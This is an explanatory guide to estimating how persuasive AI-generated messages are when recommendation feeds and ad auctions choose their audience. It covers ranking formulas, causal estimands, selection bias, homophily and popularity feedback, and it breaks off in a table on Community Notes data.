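# How to measure the persuasive effect of AI-generated content when recommendation algorithms decide who sees it

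## Background: AI-written messages and the algorithms that distribute them

AI-generated persuasive content is text, images, audio or video that a generative AI system makes and that may change what people think or do. An account can publish it as a post, or a campaign can run it as a paid advertisement. An AI system can also reply to comments in a discussion thread or talk privately with someone who has opened a chatbot. The problem of measuring the content's effect is much the same whether the sender is a covert propaganda operation or a health ministry, and whether the content is true or false.

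On large platforms, ranking algorithms largely determine who sees a message and therefore whom it can persuade. They select and order the items each user sees, usually by how likely that user is to react to them. If an algorithm shows a post mostly to people who already agree with it, the post may get many likes but change few minds.

Persuasion is a change in a person's attitude, belief or behaviour caused by a message. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) uses terms from social psychology to describe attitude change as a shift in the direction or strength of someone's evaluation of an object, idea or policy. By this definition, a lukewarm supporter of a carbon tax who becomes a firm one has changed their attitude, and so has an opponent who becomes a supporter. A measurement taken a minute after reading cannot show how long the change lasts.

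Engagement means the recorded reactions to content, such as likes, shares, comments and clicks. It differs from persuasion because people may share a post to mock it, or change their minds without leaving any recorded reaction.

### How a feed chooses

Most feeds share roughly the same design, which *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) pieces together from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes items in forbidden categories. A fast, rough model then picks candidates for the user, typically about 500 out of potentially millions. A slower, more accurate model scores each candidate, and the platform sorts them by score. A last pass adjusts the order, for example to stop one author from filling the screen.

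The number of candidate posts varies by platform. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) reports that each Facebook user has more than a thousand candidates a day, which a lightweight model cuts to about 500 before the main scoring. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the code that X released in 2025 and describes about 1,700 candidates for each timeline, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts the user doesn't follow.

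The score itself is usually a weighted sum. For each kind of reaction *k*, a model predicts the probability *p* that this user will react to this post in that way, and the platform multiplies it by a weight *w* that it has chosen:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give some of the weights from X's 2023 system: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. In an invented example, the model predicts a 10% chance that a certain user will like post A, a 2% chance of a retweet and a 1% chance of a reply. For post B, the chances are 20%, 3% and 0.2%. Post A scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205 and post B scores 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.027 = 0.157, so A ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply weight down to 5.0. If the other two weights had stayed the same, A would now score 0.12 and B 0.14, so B would rank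 higher and the posts' audiences would change even though their text had not.

No term in such a sum measures persuasion. The documentation for X's current feed code lists fifteen predicted actions, including liking, replying, lingering on a post and following its author, as well as blocking, muting and reporting, which carry negative weights (X, 2026). A platform has no record of a change of opinion to train on unless the change leads to one of these actions.

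The predictions come mostly from past behaviour. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) reduces the logic to one question: how did similar users react to similar posts? Users count as similar largely because they engaged with the same things before. The predictions are poor for any one person (on most platforms a user engages with fewer than 1% of recommended posts) but good in the aggregate, which is what shapes an audience. An AI-written post about gun control will tend to reach the kind of people who have reacted to posts about gun control.

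Early reactions then affect how many more people see a post. Instagram's *Helping creators of all sizes break through* (2025) explains that the platform first shows a new reel (a short video) to a small audience of non-followers that it expects to enjoy it. The best performers go to a slightly wider audience, the best of those to a wider one still, and so on. Lada and colleagues describe a related rule that Facebook has used, under which a post that a user has already seen becomes eligible again if it has since started an interesting conversation among the user's friends.

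Feedback of this kind makes reach uneven and hard to predict. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites a 2022 finding that the top fifth of a TikTok account's videos draw 76% of its views, and that the most viewed video is on average 64 times as popular as the median one. Narayanan also simulated a post spreading twice through the same network, with the same fixed probability that users would reshare it. Chance alone gave it a far larger audience in one run than in the other. Two equally persuasive posts can therefore reach audiences of very different sizes.

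An outsider cannot reliably tell from X's published code who will see what. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 code depended on something X had left out, including the ranking model and the working values of 30 ranking weights, which were all set to zero in the released files. X has since published weights, but this closes only part of the gap, because the probabilities used in ranking still depend on each user's private history of likes, replies and visits.

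### How an ad auction chooses

Advertisers can choose a target audience by age, region or interest, but their budgets rarely cover everyone in it. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) stresses that Facebook does not choose at random which members of the target audience see the ad. It considers the advertiser's goal, such as clicks or purchases, and its own goals, such as keeping people on the site.

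The mechanism is an auction, which Facebook runs whenever it has an advertising slot to fill for a user. *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023) sets out the publicly known rule:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The ad with the highest total value wins. The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants. A model calculates ad quality by combining user feedback with predictions from the ad's image and text. Facebook usually calculates the bid too, on the advertiser's behalf, from the advertiser's budget and stated preferences.

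Suppose two advertisers bid for a click from the same user. The first bids $10 and its ad has a 1% chance of being clicked, while the second bids $4 and its ad has a 4% chance. If the ads are of equal quality, the first is worth 10 cents and the second 16, so the lower bid wins. For a user with different tastes, the first ad might win. This is why two versions of an ad with the same budget and target audience can be shown to different kinds of people, a problem called divergent delivery.

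Political advertisers may also pay very different prices for the same audience. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*, the price can depend on whether Facebook's models classify the politician's leaning as matching the audience's. A campaign that buys the cheapest views may therefore be reaching the people who least need persuading.

### What it means for a message to cause a change

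Suppose a person might see an AI-written post in favour of a new tram line. Y(1) is the person's support for the line after seeing the post, and Y(0) is what their support would be at the same moment if they had not seen it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. The effect of the post on this person is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0).

Researchers can never observe both what a person thinks after seeing a post and what the same person would have thought without seeing it. Asking the person before and after does not fully solve this, because opinions also change for other reasons in the meantime, and people who have just answered a question may answer it differently the second time. Researchers can hope to estimate an average effect over a group by using other people's outcomes in place of the missing ones, but the estimate then depends on who those other people are.

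Some invented figures show what can go wrong. A town has 500 public-transport enthusiasts, whose support for the tram line averages 70 out of 100 without the post, and 500 motorists, whose support averages 40. The post would move an enthusiast by 1 point and a motorist by 3. The ranking algorithm predicts, correctly, that enthusiasts will react more, and shows the post to them alone. Afterwards the people who saw it average 71 and the people who did not average 40. The gap is 31 points, of which the post caused one. In general:

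observed gap = average effect on those exposed + gap that would have existed anyway

or, with D = 1 for people who saw the post, D = 0 for people who did not, and E for an average,

E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + (E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0]).

The bracketed term at the end is the bias, which is 30 points here. More data of the same kind will not shrink it. A sample of a million enthusiasts and a million motorists would give the same wrong estimate with a narrower confidence interval.

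If a coin toss decides who sees the post, each group contains about 250 enthusiasts and 250 motorists. People who see the post average 57 and people who do not average 55. The 2-point gap is the true average effect over the whole town. Randomisation makes the groups alike, on average, in everything that came before the post, including unmeasured traits. Chance differences remain, but they shrink as the groups grow.

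In the first version of the story, interest in public transport is a confounder, a factor that affects both exposure and outcome and so produces a misleading association between them. For example, days when many people carry umbrellas also have more car crashes, because rain leads people to carry umbrellas and makes the roads slippery. Ranking algorithms on social platforms constantly create such associations. Li and Gao apply this criticism to research on misinformation, where the features that seem to make false posts spread may partly reflect how a particular recommender distributes views.

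A mediator, by contrast, is a step through which a cause produces its effect. For example, an alarm clock gets people to work on time by waking them up, so waking is the mediator. Comparing only workers who were already awake at seven would make alarm clocks appear to have no effect. When researchers want to measure the effect of publishing a post, the extra reach it gains from early likes is a mediator, and holding reach constant would leave out part of that effect.

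Users also influence what they see by choosing what to follow, open or ask about. This is called self-selection, and it makes the people who see a message differ from those who don't. Members of a running club, for example, are fitter than their neighbours, but they probably were before they joined. Self-selection may be the main difficulty in measuring how much chatbots persuade people, since users decide when to start a conversation.

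The last of these terms, homophily, is the tendency of similar people to be connected to each other. For example, two friends who met at a climbing wall might buy the same climbing shoes in the same month because they both needed shoes, even though it looks as if one copied the other. Similarly, when an AI-written post seems to pass from friend to friend and opinions shift along the way, shared tastes may explain much of the pattern.

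### What survey experiments have established

Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from experiments in which they showed participants the message directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, reviews these experiments. They generally measure how far people agree with a statement before and after reading an AI-written text or talking to a chatbot. AI systems were at least as persuasive as non-expert humans, and in static text they can match experts. In one experiment with 25,982 participants, AI-written text moved opinions on policy issues by 9 percentage points and human-written text by 8. In another, with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda had an effect of 21.2 points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. Conversations that aimed to reduce belief in conspiracy theories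 lowered it by 16.5 points, and the effect was still present two months later. These figures can't be ranked against each other because the studies measured effects in different ways. Tailoring the message to the person added about 3 points in some studies and little or nothing in others. One study found that a tenfold increase in training compute made a model about 1.8 points more persuasive, so results from models of 2025 and earlier may understate how persuasive current ones can be.

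Evidence from outside the laboratory is much more limited. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies investigated influence operations that used their models and found little sign that people had widely shared the content. Getting a message in front of people often costs more than generating it. Bengio and colleagues list the role of AI systems that distribute content, such as social media platforms, among the gaps in the evidence.

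The survey experiments could hardly fill that gap because they hold distribution fixed. The researcher assigns the message to people who have agreed to take part, and they read it. An experiment on the whole town would estimate the tram post's average effect at 2 points. But the feed showed the post only to people whom it moved by 1 point, and a feed that favoured angry replies might have shown it to the motorists, whom it moved by 3. So we still don't know how much AI-written messages persuade when an algorithm and the audience's own choices determine who sees them, even where the survey results are solid.

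## Decide which effect to estimate

The tram post has two averages, 2 points for the whole town and 1 point for the people who saw it. Both are correct answers to "how persuasive is this post?", but the tram company could not work out from either one alone how much support it gained by publishing.

In *What is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart ask researchers to define the quantity they want to know (the estimand) precisely and without relying on any statistical model. In a study of persuasion, this means naming the message, the people, the outcome, when the outcome is measured and what the people would have seen instead.

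The size of the effect depends heavily on when opinions are measured, and also on what people would have seen instead. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an AI system or a human tried to change participants' views on British policy issues through text conversations. Among the participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The study measured these effects against a chat with a chatbot about a non-political topic. On a feed, someone who isn't shown an AI-written post sees whichever post ranks next, and if that post argues for the same thing, the AI-written one makes less difference.

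### Five quantities that go by the same name

The simplest quantity is the effect per exposure in a fixed population, which is the average change if everyone in a stated group saw the message once. Write τᵢ for the effect on person *i*, that is, Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0). For a group of *n* people,

effect per exposure = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) / n

For the whole town, this effect is 2 points. Survey experiments usually estimate this kind of effect for the sort of people who take part in them.

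On a platform, each person also has a chance of exposure, qᵢ, which depends largely on the ranking algorithm. The total effect of a post is the sum over people of the chance of exposure times the effect on that person:

total effect = q₁τ₁ + q₂τ₂ + … + qₙτₙ

The feed showed the tram post to all 500 enthusiasts (q = 1) and to no motorists (q = 0). Adding up how far the post moved each person up the 100-point scale gives a total effect of 500 points. Dividing that total by the expected number of viewers, q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ = 500, gives an average effect of 1 point on the audience the platform reached.

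This formula assumes that each person sees the post at most once and that the post has no effect on people who don't see it. If viewers persuade people who haven't seen it, the total has to include those people too. In that case, it is safer to define the total directly as the sum of everyone's opinions if the account publishes the post minus the sum if it doesn't.

A tempting shortcut is to take the effect per exposure from a survey and multiply it by the number of viewers. For the tram post that gives 2 × 500 = 1,000 points, twice the true figure. The exact relation is

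total effect = n × (average q × average τ + covariance of q and τ)

The covariance is positive if the people most likely to see the post are the ones it moves most, and negative if they are the ones it moves least. In the town, the average q is 0.5, the average τ is 2 and the covariance is −0.5, so the total is 1,000 × (0.5 × 2 − 0.5) = 500. Ranking posts by predicted reactions doesn't ensure that the covariance is zero.

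Effects can vary a lot with what people already think. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agreed had less room to move. If a feed showed AI-written arguments mainly to sympathisers, the survey average would probably overstate AI's advantage in that feed.

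The shortcut can still be informative when reach differs greatly. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand applied it to vaccine-related links on Facebook in early 2021. In randomised experiments, they showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories. They used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links, then combined each prediction with the number of users who had viewed the link. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views.

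CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by a total of 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, while vaccine-sceptical links without a flag lowered them by 2.28, about 46 times as much. A rough calculation supports the first figure. The flagged links had 8.7 million views among 233 million users, or about 0.04 views each, and false claims lowered intentions by 1.5 points when seen, which makes about 0.06. A modest mismatch between the survey participants and the links' real readers could easily reverse a gap of 20%, but it would not reverse a 46-fold gap. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues more generally that research has concentrated too much on how strongly a message affects each person who sees it and too little on how many people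 see it.

When the outcome is yes or no, such as a vote, researchers sometimes report a persuasion rate instead. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) defines it as the share of people who take an action if exposed, among those who would not take it otherwise. Suppose a post raises support for a ballot measure by 2 percentage points and turns nobody against it. If 90% of viewers would have supported the measure anyway, the post persuaded 2 of the remaining 10 in every hundred, a rate of 20%. If only 50% would have, the rate is 4%. The post won the same number of votes per viewer in both cases, so a campaign that wants votes should use the percentage-point effect.

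A campaign that already employs writers also needs to estimate the effect of replacing human content with AI content, which is the total effect of the AI post minus the total effect of the human post it replaces. If the campaign would otherwise have published nothing, the second total is zero, and the entire effect of the AI post is attributable to AI.

Most of the evidence on replacement holds exposure equal, and the results vary. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference between AI and humans, but large differences between studies. In one experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's answers to trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system and by 9 after talking to a human. Hackenburg and colleagues, using newer models, found that AI beat elite competitive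 debaters by 4.6 points. When they limited the AI to human typing speed and about 50 words a message, it tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. AI's advantage may therefore be smaller in a short post than in a long conversation.

The last quantity is the effect on a whole platform when everyone uses AI to write. It is the sum, over all users, of the opinion each would hold in that world minus the opinion each would hold if humans wrote everything:

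platform-wide effect = sum over *i* of [Yᵢ(everyone uses AI) − Yᵢ(nobody does)]

Adding up the effects of single posts does not give the effect across the whole platform, because posts compete for the same views and opposing campaigns partly cancel each other out. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of exposure and that most people will keep reading little political news. That forecast could be right about the platform as a whole even if some AI-written posts do very well.

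### Splitting a difference into content and reach

Suppose an AI-written post moves its viewers by 0.4 points on average and gets 30,000 views, while a human-written post on the same subject moves its viewers by 0.5 points and gets 10,000. If every view comes from a different person, the AI post has the larger total effect (12,000 points versus 5,000), even though its effect per viewer is smaller.

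To see how much of the difference comes from content and how much from reach, start with the human post and change one thing at a time. Swapping in the AI post's effect per view while keeping 10,000 views costs 1,000 points. Raising the views to 30,000 then adds 8,000. But one could equally raise the views first, and the split comes out differently:

| Order | Content | Reach | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
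| Content first | (0.4 − 0.5) × 10,000 = −1,000 | 0.4 × 20,000 = +8,000 | +7,000 |
| Reach first | (0.4 − 0.5) × 30,000 = −3,000 | 0.5 × 20,000 = +10,000 | +7,000 |

The 2,000-point difference between the two orders is the loss from showing the extra 20,000 people the weaker message. This loss counts toward the reach effect if content changes first, and toward the content effect if reach changes first. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) gives the standard names for these effects. When content changes first, the −1,000 is the natural direct effect and the +8,000 is the total indirect effect. When reach changes first, the +10,000 is the natural indirect effect and the −3,000 is the total direct effect.

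A particular decision may call for one split over the other, though neither is correct in general. If the campaign is considering paying an editor to make the AI post as persuasive as the human one, and expects the post to keep its 30,000 views, the editing would add 3,000 points. If the platform instead cut the unedited AI post's reach to 10,000 views, the campaign would lose 8,000 points. Averaging the two orders gives −2,000 and +9,000, neither of which is the effect in either case.

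Both splits also assume that the 0.1-point gap comes from the posts, but it might come from the viewers. Suppose the AI post would have moved the human post's 10,000 viewers by 0.6 points, and its average was only 0.4 because most of its extra viewers already agreed with it. Then changing the content alone adds 1,000 points, and changing the audience adds the other 6,000. The content effect is now positive instead of negative, even though the views and totals are the same. To find out whether the gap comes from the posts or the viewers, a researcher has to show both posts to the same kind of people.

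### Whether to remove the algorithm's influence

If the question is about wording, the algorithm's choice of audience is something to remove. Strictly, the confounder is the users' own interests, which the algorithm turns into differences in exposure. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, show how badly this can mislead with an invented audience of "Poets" and "Quants". An ad called Words raises the response rate by 12 percentage points among Poets and 31 among Quants. An ad called Numbers raises it by 8 and 29, so Words is better for everybody. The algorithm, however, shows Words to a group that is 42% Quants and Numbers to a group that is 74% Quants. The averages come out as

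Words: 0.58 × 12 + 0.42 × 31 ≈ 20

Numbers: 0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 29 ≈ 24

and the worse ad appears to win. If both ads had reached the same mix, with 57% Quants, Words would have won by 23 to 20.

Braun and Schwartz distinguish balance from representativeness. Balance means the same mix of people sees each ad, which is enough for a fair comparison among the people reached. Representativeness means those people resemble the whole intended audience. An experimenter who wants to apply the result to that audience needs both.

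An estimate of the effect of publishing should include the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm is a mediator. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) used three language models to write ads for four demographic groups and ran the ads on Meta's platforms. Cues in the ads shifted delivery toward the intended group by up to 8% without any targeting instructions. The personalised ads did not significantly raise engagement, so for an advertiser the change in audience may be the more important effect of the AI's writing. According to *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, 2026), much synthetic content is optimised to grab attention, rank high in search or exploit algorithmic trends. An evaluation that held reach fixed would miss the reach that such content is designed to gain.

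Comparing only AI and human posts that got the same number of views, as some researchers do to hold reach fixed, can introduce a new bias. Suppose AI wording and a hot topic both attract views. The number of views is then what statisticians call a collider, a variable affected by two others. An AI post that got 10,000 views probably had a duller topic than a human post that got 10,000, so the comparison sets AI posts on duller topics against human posts on hotter ones. If people's opinions on hot topics are harder to shift, the AI posts will look more persuasive than they are.

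The recommender can also continue to shape a campaign's effect after the campaign ends. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo and Yao (2026) studied a campaign on a short-video platform that aimed to weaken late-night viewing habits. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo and Yao attribute this to the recommender updating in response to demand for the promoted videos that it had not previously detected. An evaluator who counted only reactions to the campaign's own videos would have missed this.

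The algorithm is part of the treatment when an evaluator compares whole deployments, such as two campaigns as they would run on Facebook. The evaluator then doesn't need to separate the effect of the message from the effect of its delivery, but the result applies only to the combinations of message and delivery that were tested.

### What scholars, advertisers and risk assessors want to know

Scholars usually want to isolate the effect of the content. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), for example, examines how the comments under a post affect the people who see it. The ads in its experiment had the same post, equal numbers of shares and similar average reactions, and the campaign was set up to limit differences in delivery, so that only the comments varied. A finding of this kind can test a theory about human behaviour and may carry over to other platforms. Some businesses want the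 same thing. Braun and Schwartz imagine a landscaper who tests whether to present water-saving gardens as beautiful or as sustainable, and will also use the answer in offline advertising, where Facebook's algorithm doesn't choose the audience.

An advertising agency that will run the winning ad on the same platform needs the opposite, an estimate that includes the algorithm's effect, because it is paying for the algorithm as well as the ad space. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* that delivery algorithms are "part of the treatment" in Meta's tests and that this is intentional. Four of the five researchers work for Meta at least part-time, so they have some interest in defending its tools. But Braun and Schwartz, who criticise those tools, agree that an agency may want the algorithm left in, provided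 that it doesn't change between the test and the campaign. That condition may not hold, because platforms revise their algorithms, as X did with its ranking weights.

Risk assessors are closer to the agency than to the scholar, since they want to know what would happen if someone used the content. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. It estimated that persuading one voter, including the cost of exposure, costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. It still concluded that chatbots probably weren't a serious threat yet, because campaigns could not easily get large numbers of voters to talk to one, though it expected the risk to grow with chatbot use. Models have improved since then, but Hackenburg and colleagues still point out that the conversations in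 their study, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

A risk assessor therefore has good reason to ask for two separate estimates for each kind of person, the effect per exposure and the chance of exposure. When a platform changes its algorithm or more people start using chatbots, the assessor can then put new chances of exposure into the formula without repeating every persuasion experiment, which a single deployment figure would not allow.

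The table below lists the quantity to estimate for each question and designs that can estimate it. Advertising platforms offer two of these designs. A lift test withholds a campaign from a random group of eligible people, and an A/B test compares campaigns without a held-out group.

| Evaluator's question | Quantity | Designs that can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Would this message persuade people in general? | Effect per exposure in a fixed population | Survey experiment on a representative sample; feed experiment that shows the message to randomly chosen users |
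| Did it persuade the people the platform chose? | Effect on the audience reached | Lift test, adjusted for the share of people who saw the ad; feed experiment that withholds the post at random just before display; some natural experiments |
| What did publishing it achieve? | Total effect of a post | Random choice of which posts to publish, with outcomes measured for everyone who could have seen them; for ads, the gap in a lift test times the number of eligible people |
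| Is AI wording more persuasive than human wording? | Replacement effect at equal exposure | Survey or feed experiment that assigns the two versions at random; A/B test, but only if both versions reach the same kinds of people |
| What would a campaign gain by switching to AI writers? | Replacement effect including reach | A lift test for each version, run at the same time with the same budget, comparing total effects |
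| What if everyone used AI? | Platform-wide effect | Random assignment of whole communities or separate markets; natural experiments that affect a whole platform |

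## Find out how ranking, self-selection and homophily distort the figures

An evaluator who can't run an experiment may still have survey data on whether people saw an AI-written post and whether they agree with it. The difference in agreement between people who saw the post and people who didn't can overstate or understate the post's effect by far more than any plausible size of that effect.

### How a post that persuades nobody can look persuasive

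In the tram example, the observed gap was the effect on the people who saw the post plus the gap that would have existed anyway, which statisticians call selection bias. To see why this always holds, start with the observed gap, where D = 1 again marks the people who saw the post:

E[Y(1) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0].

Now subtract and add back the average opinion that the viewers would have held without the post, E[Y(0) | D=1]:

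(E[Y(1) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=1]) + (E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0]).

The first bracket is the effect on the viewers and the second is the selection bias. The equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds for every post on every platform.

Suppose a feed could show a post to 1,000 sympathisers, 60% of whom already agree with it, and 1,000 other people, 20% of whom already agree. It shows the post to 80% of the sympathisers and 10% of the others, and the post changes nobody's mind.

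| | Sympathisers who agree | Others who agree | All who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the post | 480 of 800 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 500 of 900 (55.6%) |
| Did not see it | 120 of 200 (60%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 300 of 1,100 (27.3%) |

The gap is 28.3 points, about three times the 9-point effect of AI-written text in the survey experiment with 25,982 participants. None of the gap comes from persuasion, since it disappears within each group.

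With two groups like these, the bias is the product of two differences:

bias = (share of sympathisers among viewers − share among non-viewers) × (sympathisers' agreement without the post − others' agreement without it)

In this example, the bias is (0.889 − 0.182) × 40 = 28.3 points. Even if the share of sympathisers differed by only 2.5 percentage points between viewers and non-viewers, the bias would be 1 point, which might be as large as the whole effect of many real posts.

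The bias can also hide a real effect. Suppose the feed promotes posts that draw angry replies, so it shows the post to 10% of the sympathisers and 80% of the others, and the post raises agreement by 5 points in both groups. Agreement is then 29.4% among viewers and 52.7% among non-viewers, so the post appears to have lowered agreement by 23 points.

Comparing people within each group gives the right answer in these examples only because the feed ignored their views when choosing which of them to show the post. Self-selection tends to break that condition. In the useless post example, if sympathisers who already agree are more likely to follow the account, 510 of those 600 people might see the post, compared with 290 of the 400 who don't agree. Agreement among sympathisers would then be 64% for viewers and 45% for non-viewers. Statistical adjustment could remove this gap only if the evaluator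 had measured whatever led people to follow the account.

### Why friends' opinions move together

Evaluators often test whether a post's message spread from person to person by checking whether people came to agree with it after their friends did. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate the problem with this test using two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey's example may have inspired Ian (contagion), they may have become friends because both love thrills (homophily), or the bridge may be collapsing. On a social platform, a ranking algorithm that shows both friends the same post is a shared cause, like the collapsing bridge, and can lead both to agree with the message even if neither influenced the other.

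Their causal diagram uses X for a person's hidden traits, Y for an opinion or behaviour that researchers can observe, and A for friendship, with *i* for Ian and *j* for Joey. An arrow means that one thing affects another.

| Arrow | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Xⱼ → Yⱼ(t−1) | Joey's traits affect what Joey thinks at first |
| Xⱼ → Aᵢⱼ ← Xᵢ | Both people's traits affect whether Ian counts Joey as a friend |
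| Xᵢ → Yᵢ(t) | Ian's traits affect what Ian thinks later |
| Yᵢ(t−1) → Yᵢ(t) | Ian's earlier opinion affects his later one |
| Yⱼ(t−1) → Yᵢ(t) | Contagion: if they are friends, Joey's opinion changes Ian's |

Delete the last arrow, and a chain still connects the two opinions:

Yⱼ(t−1) ← Xⱼ → Aᵢⱼ ← Xᵢ → Yᵢ(t)

Joey's opinion is evidence of his traits. Because he and Ian are friends, Joey's traits are evidence of Ian's, which help predict Ian's opinion. Friendship is a collider, meaning that both people's traits affect whether they become friends, so studying only pairs of friends creates a statistical association between Joey's opinion and Ian's. Controlling for Ian's earlier opinion doesn't remove this association, and neither does assuming that every relationship between variables is linear. Exactly the same data can arise with or without contagion, so collecting more data of the same kind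 won't distinguish the two.

Shalizi and Thomas explain that the problem would be solved if researchers had measured either everything through which the hidden traits affect opinions or everything through which they affect friendships. Researchers need knowledge of the subject to judge whether either condition holds, because they cannot tell from the data alone. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a 2009 study in which Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan matched users of an instant-messaging network on 46 characteristics before estimating how much friends influenced each other to adopt a new service. A love of gadgets, which was not among the 46, could still have drawn people together and led them to adopt the service.

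Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who studied obesity among friends, had proposed a cleverer check. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should mainly influence Ian rather than the reverse, whereas a new fast-food restaurant nearby would affect both. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. The simulated people preferred to name friends with middling traits, so those named differed systematically from those who named them. In about 77% of the simulations, the estimated effect of the named friend on the person who named them was larger than the reverse, which would count as a sign of influence under the check.

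Contagion and homophily can also make a personal trait look like the cause of an opinion. In another simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave people random opinions and had them copy randomly chosen friends, most of whom shared their social type. Opinion soon became correlated with type, although type had no effect on opinion, and the correlation reversed later in the same run. Similarly, an evaluator who saw an AI-written slogan spread among young people might conclude that its wording appeals to them, when the slogan may simply have started in that group.

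### How early reactions feed later reach

Luck matters even more on platforms that give extra reach to posts that do well early. The experiments that isolate this feedback used songs, comments and questions rather than AI-written persuasion, but the mechanism doesn't depend on who wrote the item.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unknown songs and download them. Some participants chose without knowing what others had done. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where every song started with zero downloads and participants could see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each one. Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose alone, and the same song could do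 well in one world and poorly in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Both the inequality and the unpredictability grew in a second experiment, which sorted the songs by downloads instead of placing them at random. It also listed the songs in a single column instead of a grid, so the sorting may not account for all of the increase. Salganik and Watts later inverted the popularity figures in an experiment with 12,207 participants, and *Leading the Herd Astray* reports that the false popularity became real for most songs.

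If an AI-written post beats a human-written one on a real platform, nobody can rerun the week to find out whether it would usually win. Comparing many posts of each kind reduces the role of luck but doesn't correct for differences in who saw them.

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of visible votes by randomly altering the ratings of 101,281 comments on a live news site over five months. According to MIT News, a false up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote for the comment and raised its final rating by 25%. False down-votes attracted more down-votes, but other users cancelled them out with extra up-votes. The up-vote effect appeared for politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT or general news.

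The site listed comments by time, so a better position can't explain the 25%. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the altered votes drew attention to the comments and led to more voting, but also made people judge the comments differently. The votes don't measure whether anyone came to share a comment's view of its subject, such as a tax.

On Reddit, a higher score moves a post up the page. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) randomly gave each of 93,019 new Reddit posts an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. One up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average and made a final score of at least 2,000 about 25% more likely. Glenski and Weninger attribute these effects to the extra visibility, which is plausible, but they didn't count views.

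*Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 experiment that counted views on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. Among 22,856 questions, those given random up-votes got about 12 more views over four weeks than the average of 75 for the rest, and their chance of gaining a new answer rose from 56% to 65%. Nearly a third of the original sample had dropped out by then, often because users had deleted their questions, and the losses were somewhat heavier in the control group, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

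An AI-written post may likewise lead in likes because a small head start grew. The final count looks the same whether the wording won the first likes or fake accounts supplied them. The reach that followed is part of the post's total effect in the first case, but shouldn't be credited to the wording in the second.

### What Community Notes can show about AI-generated misinformation

Researchers have studied AI-generated misinformation on X using Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write explanatory notes on misleading posts. X displays a note publicly once enough raters with differing perspectives find it helpful.

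Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that had at least one helpful note. They classed 6,024 of them, or 7.3%, as AI-generated. On average these posts outperformed the other misleading posts on every measure:

| | Raw difference | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
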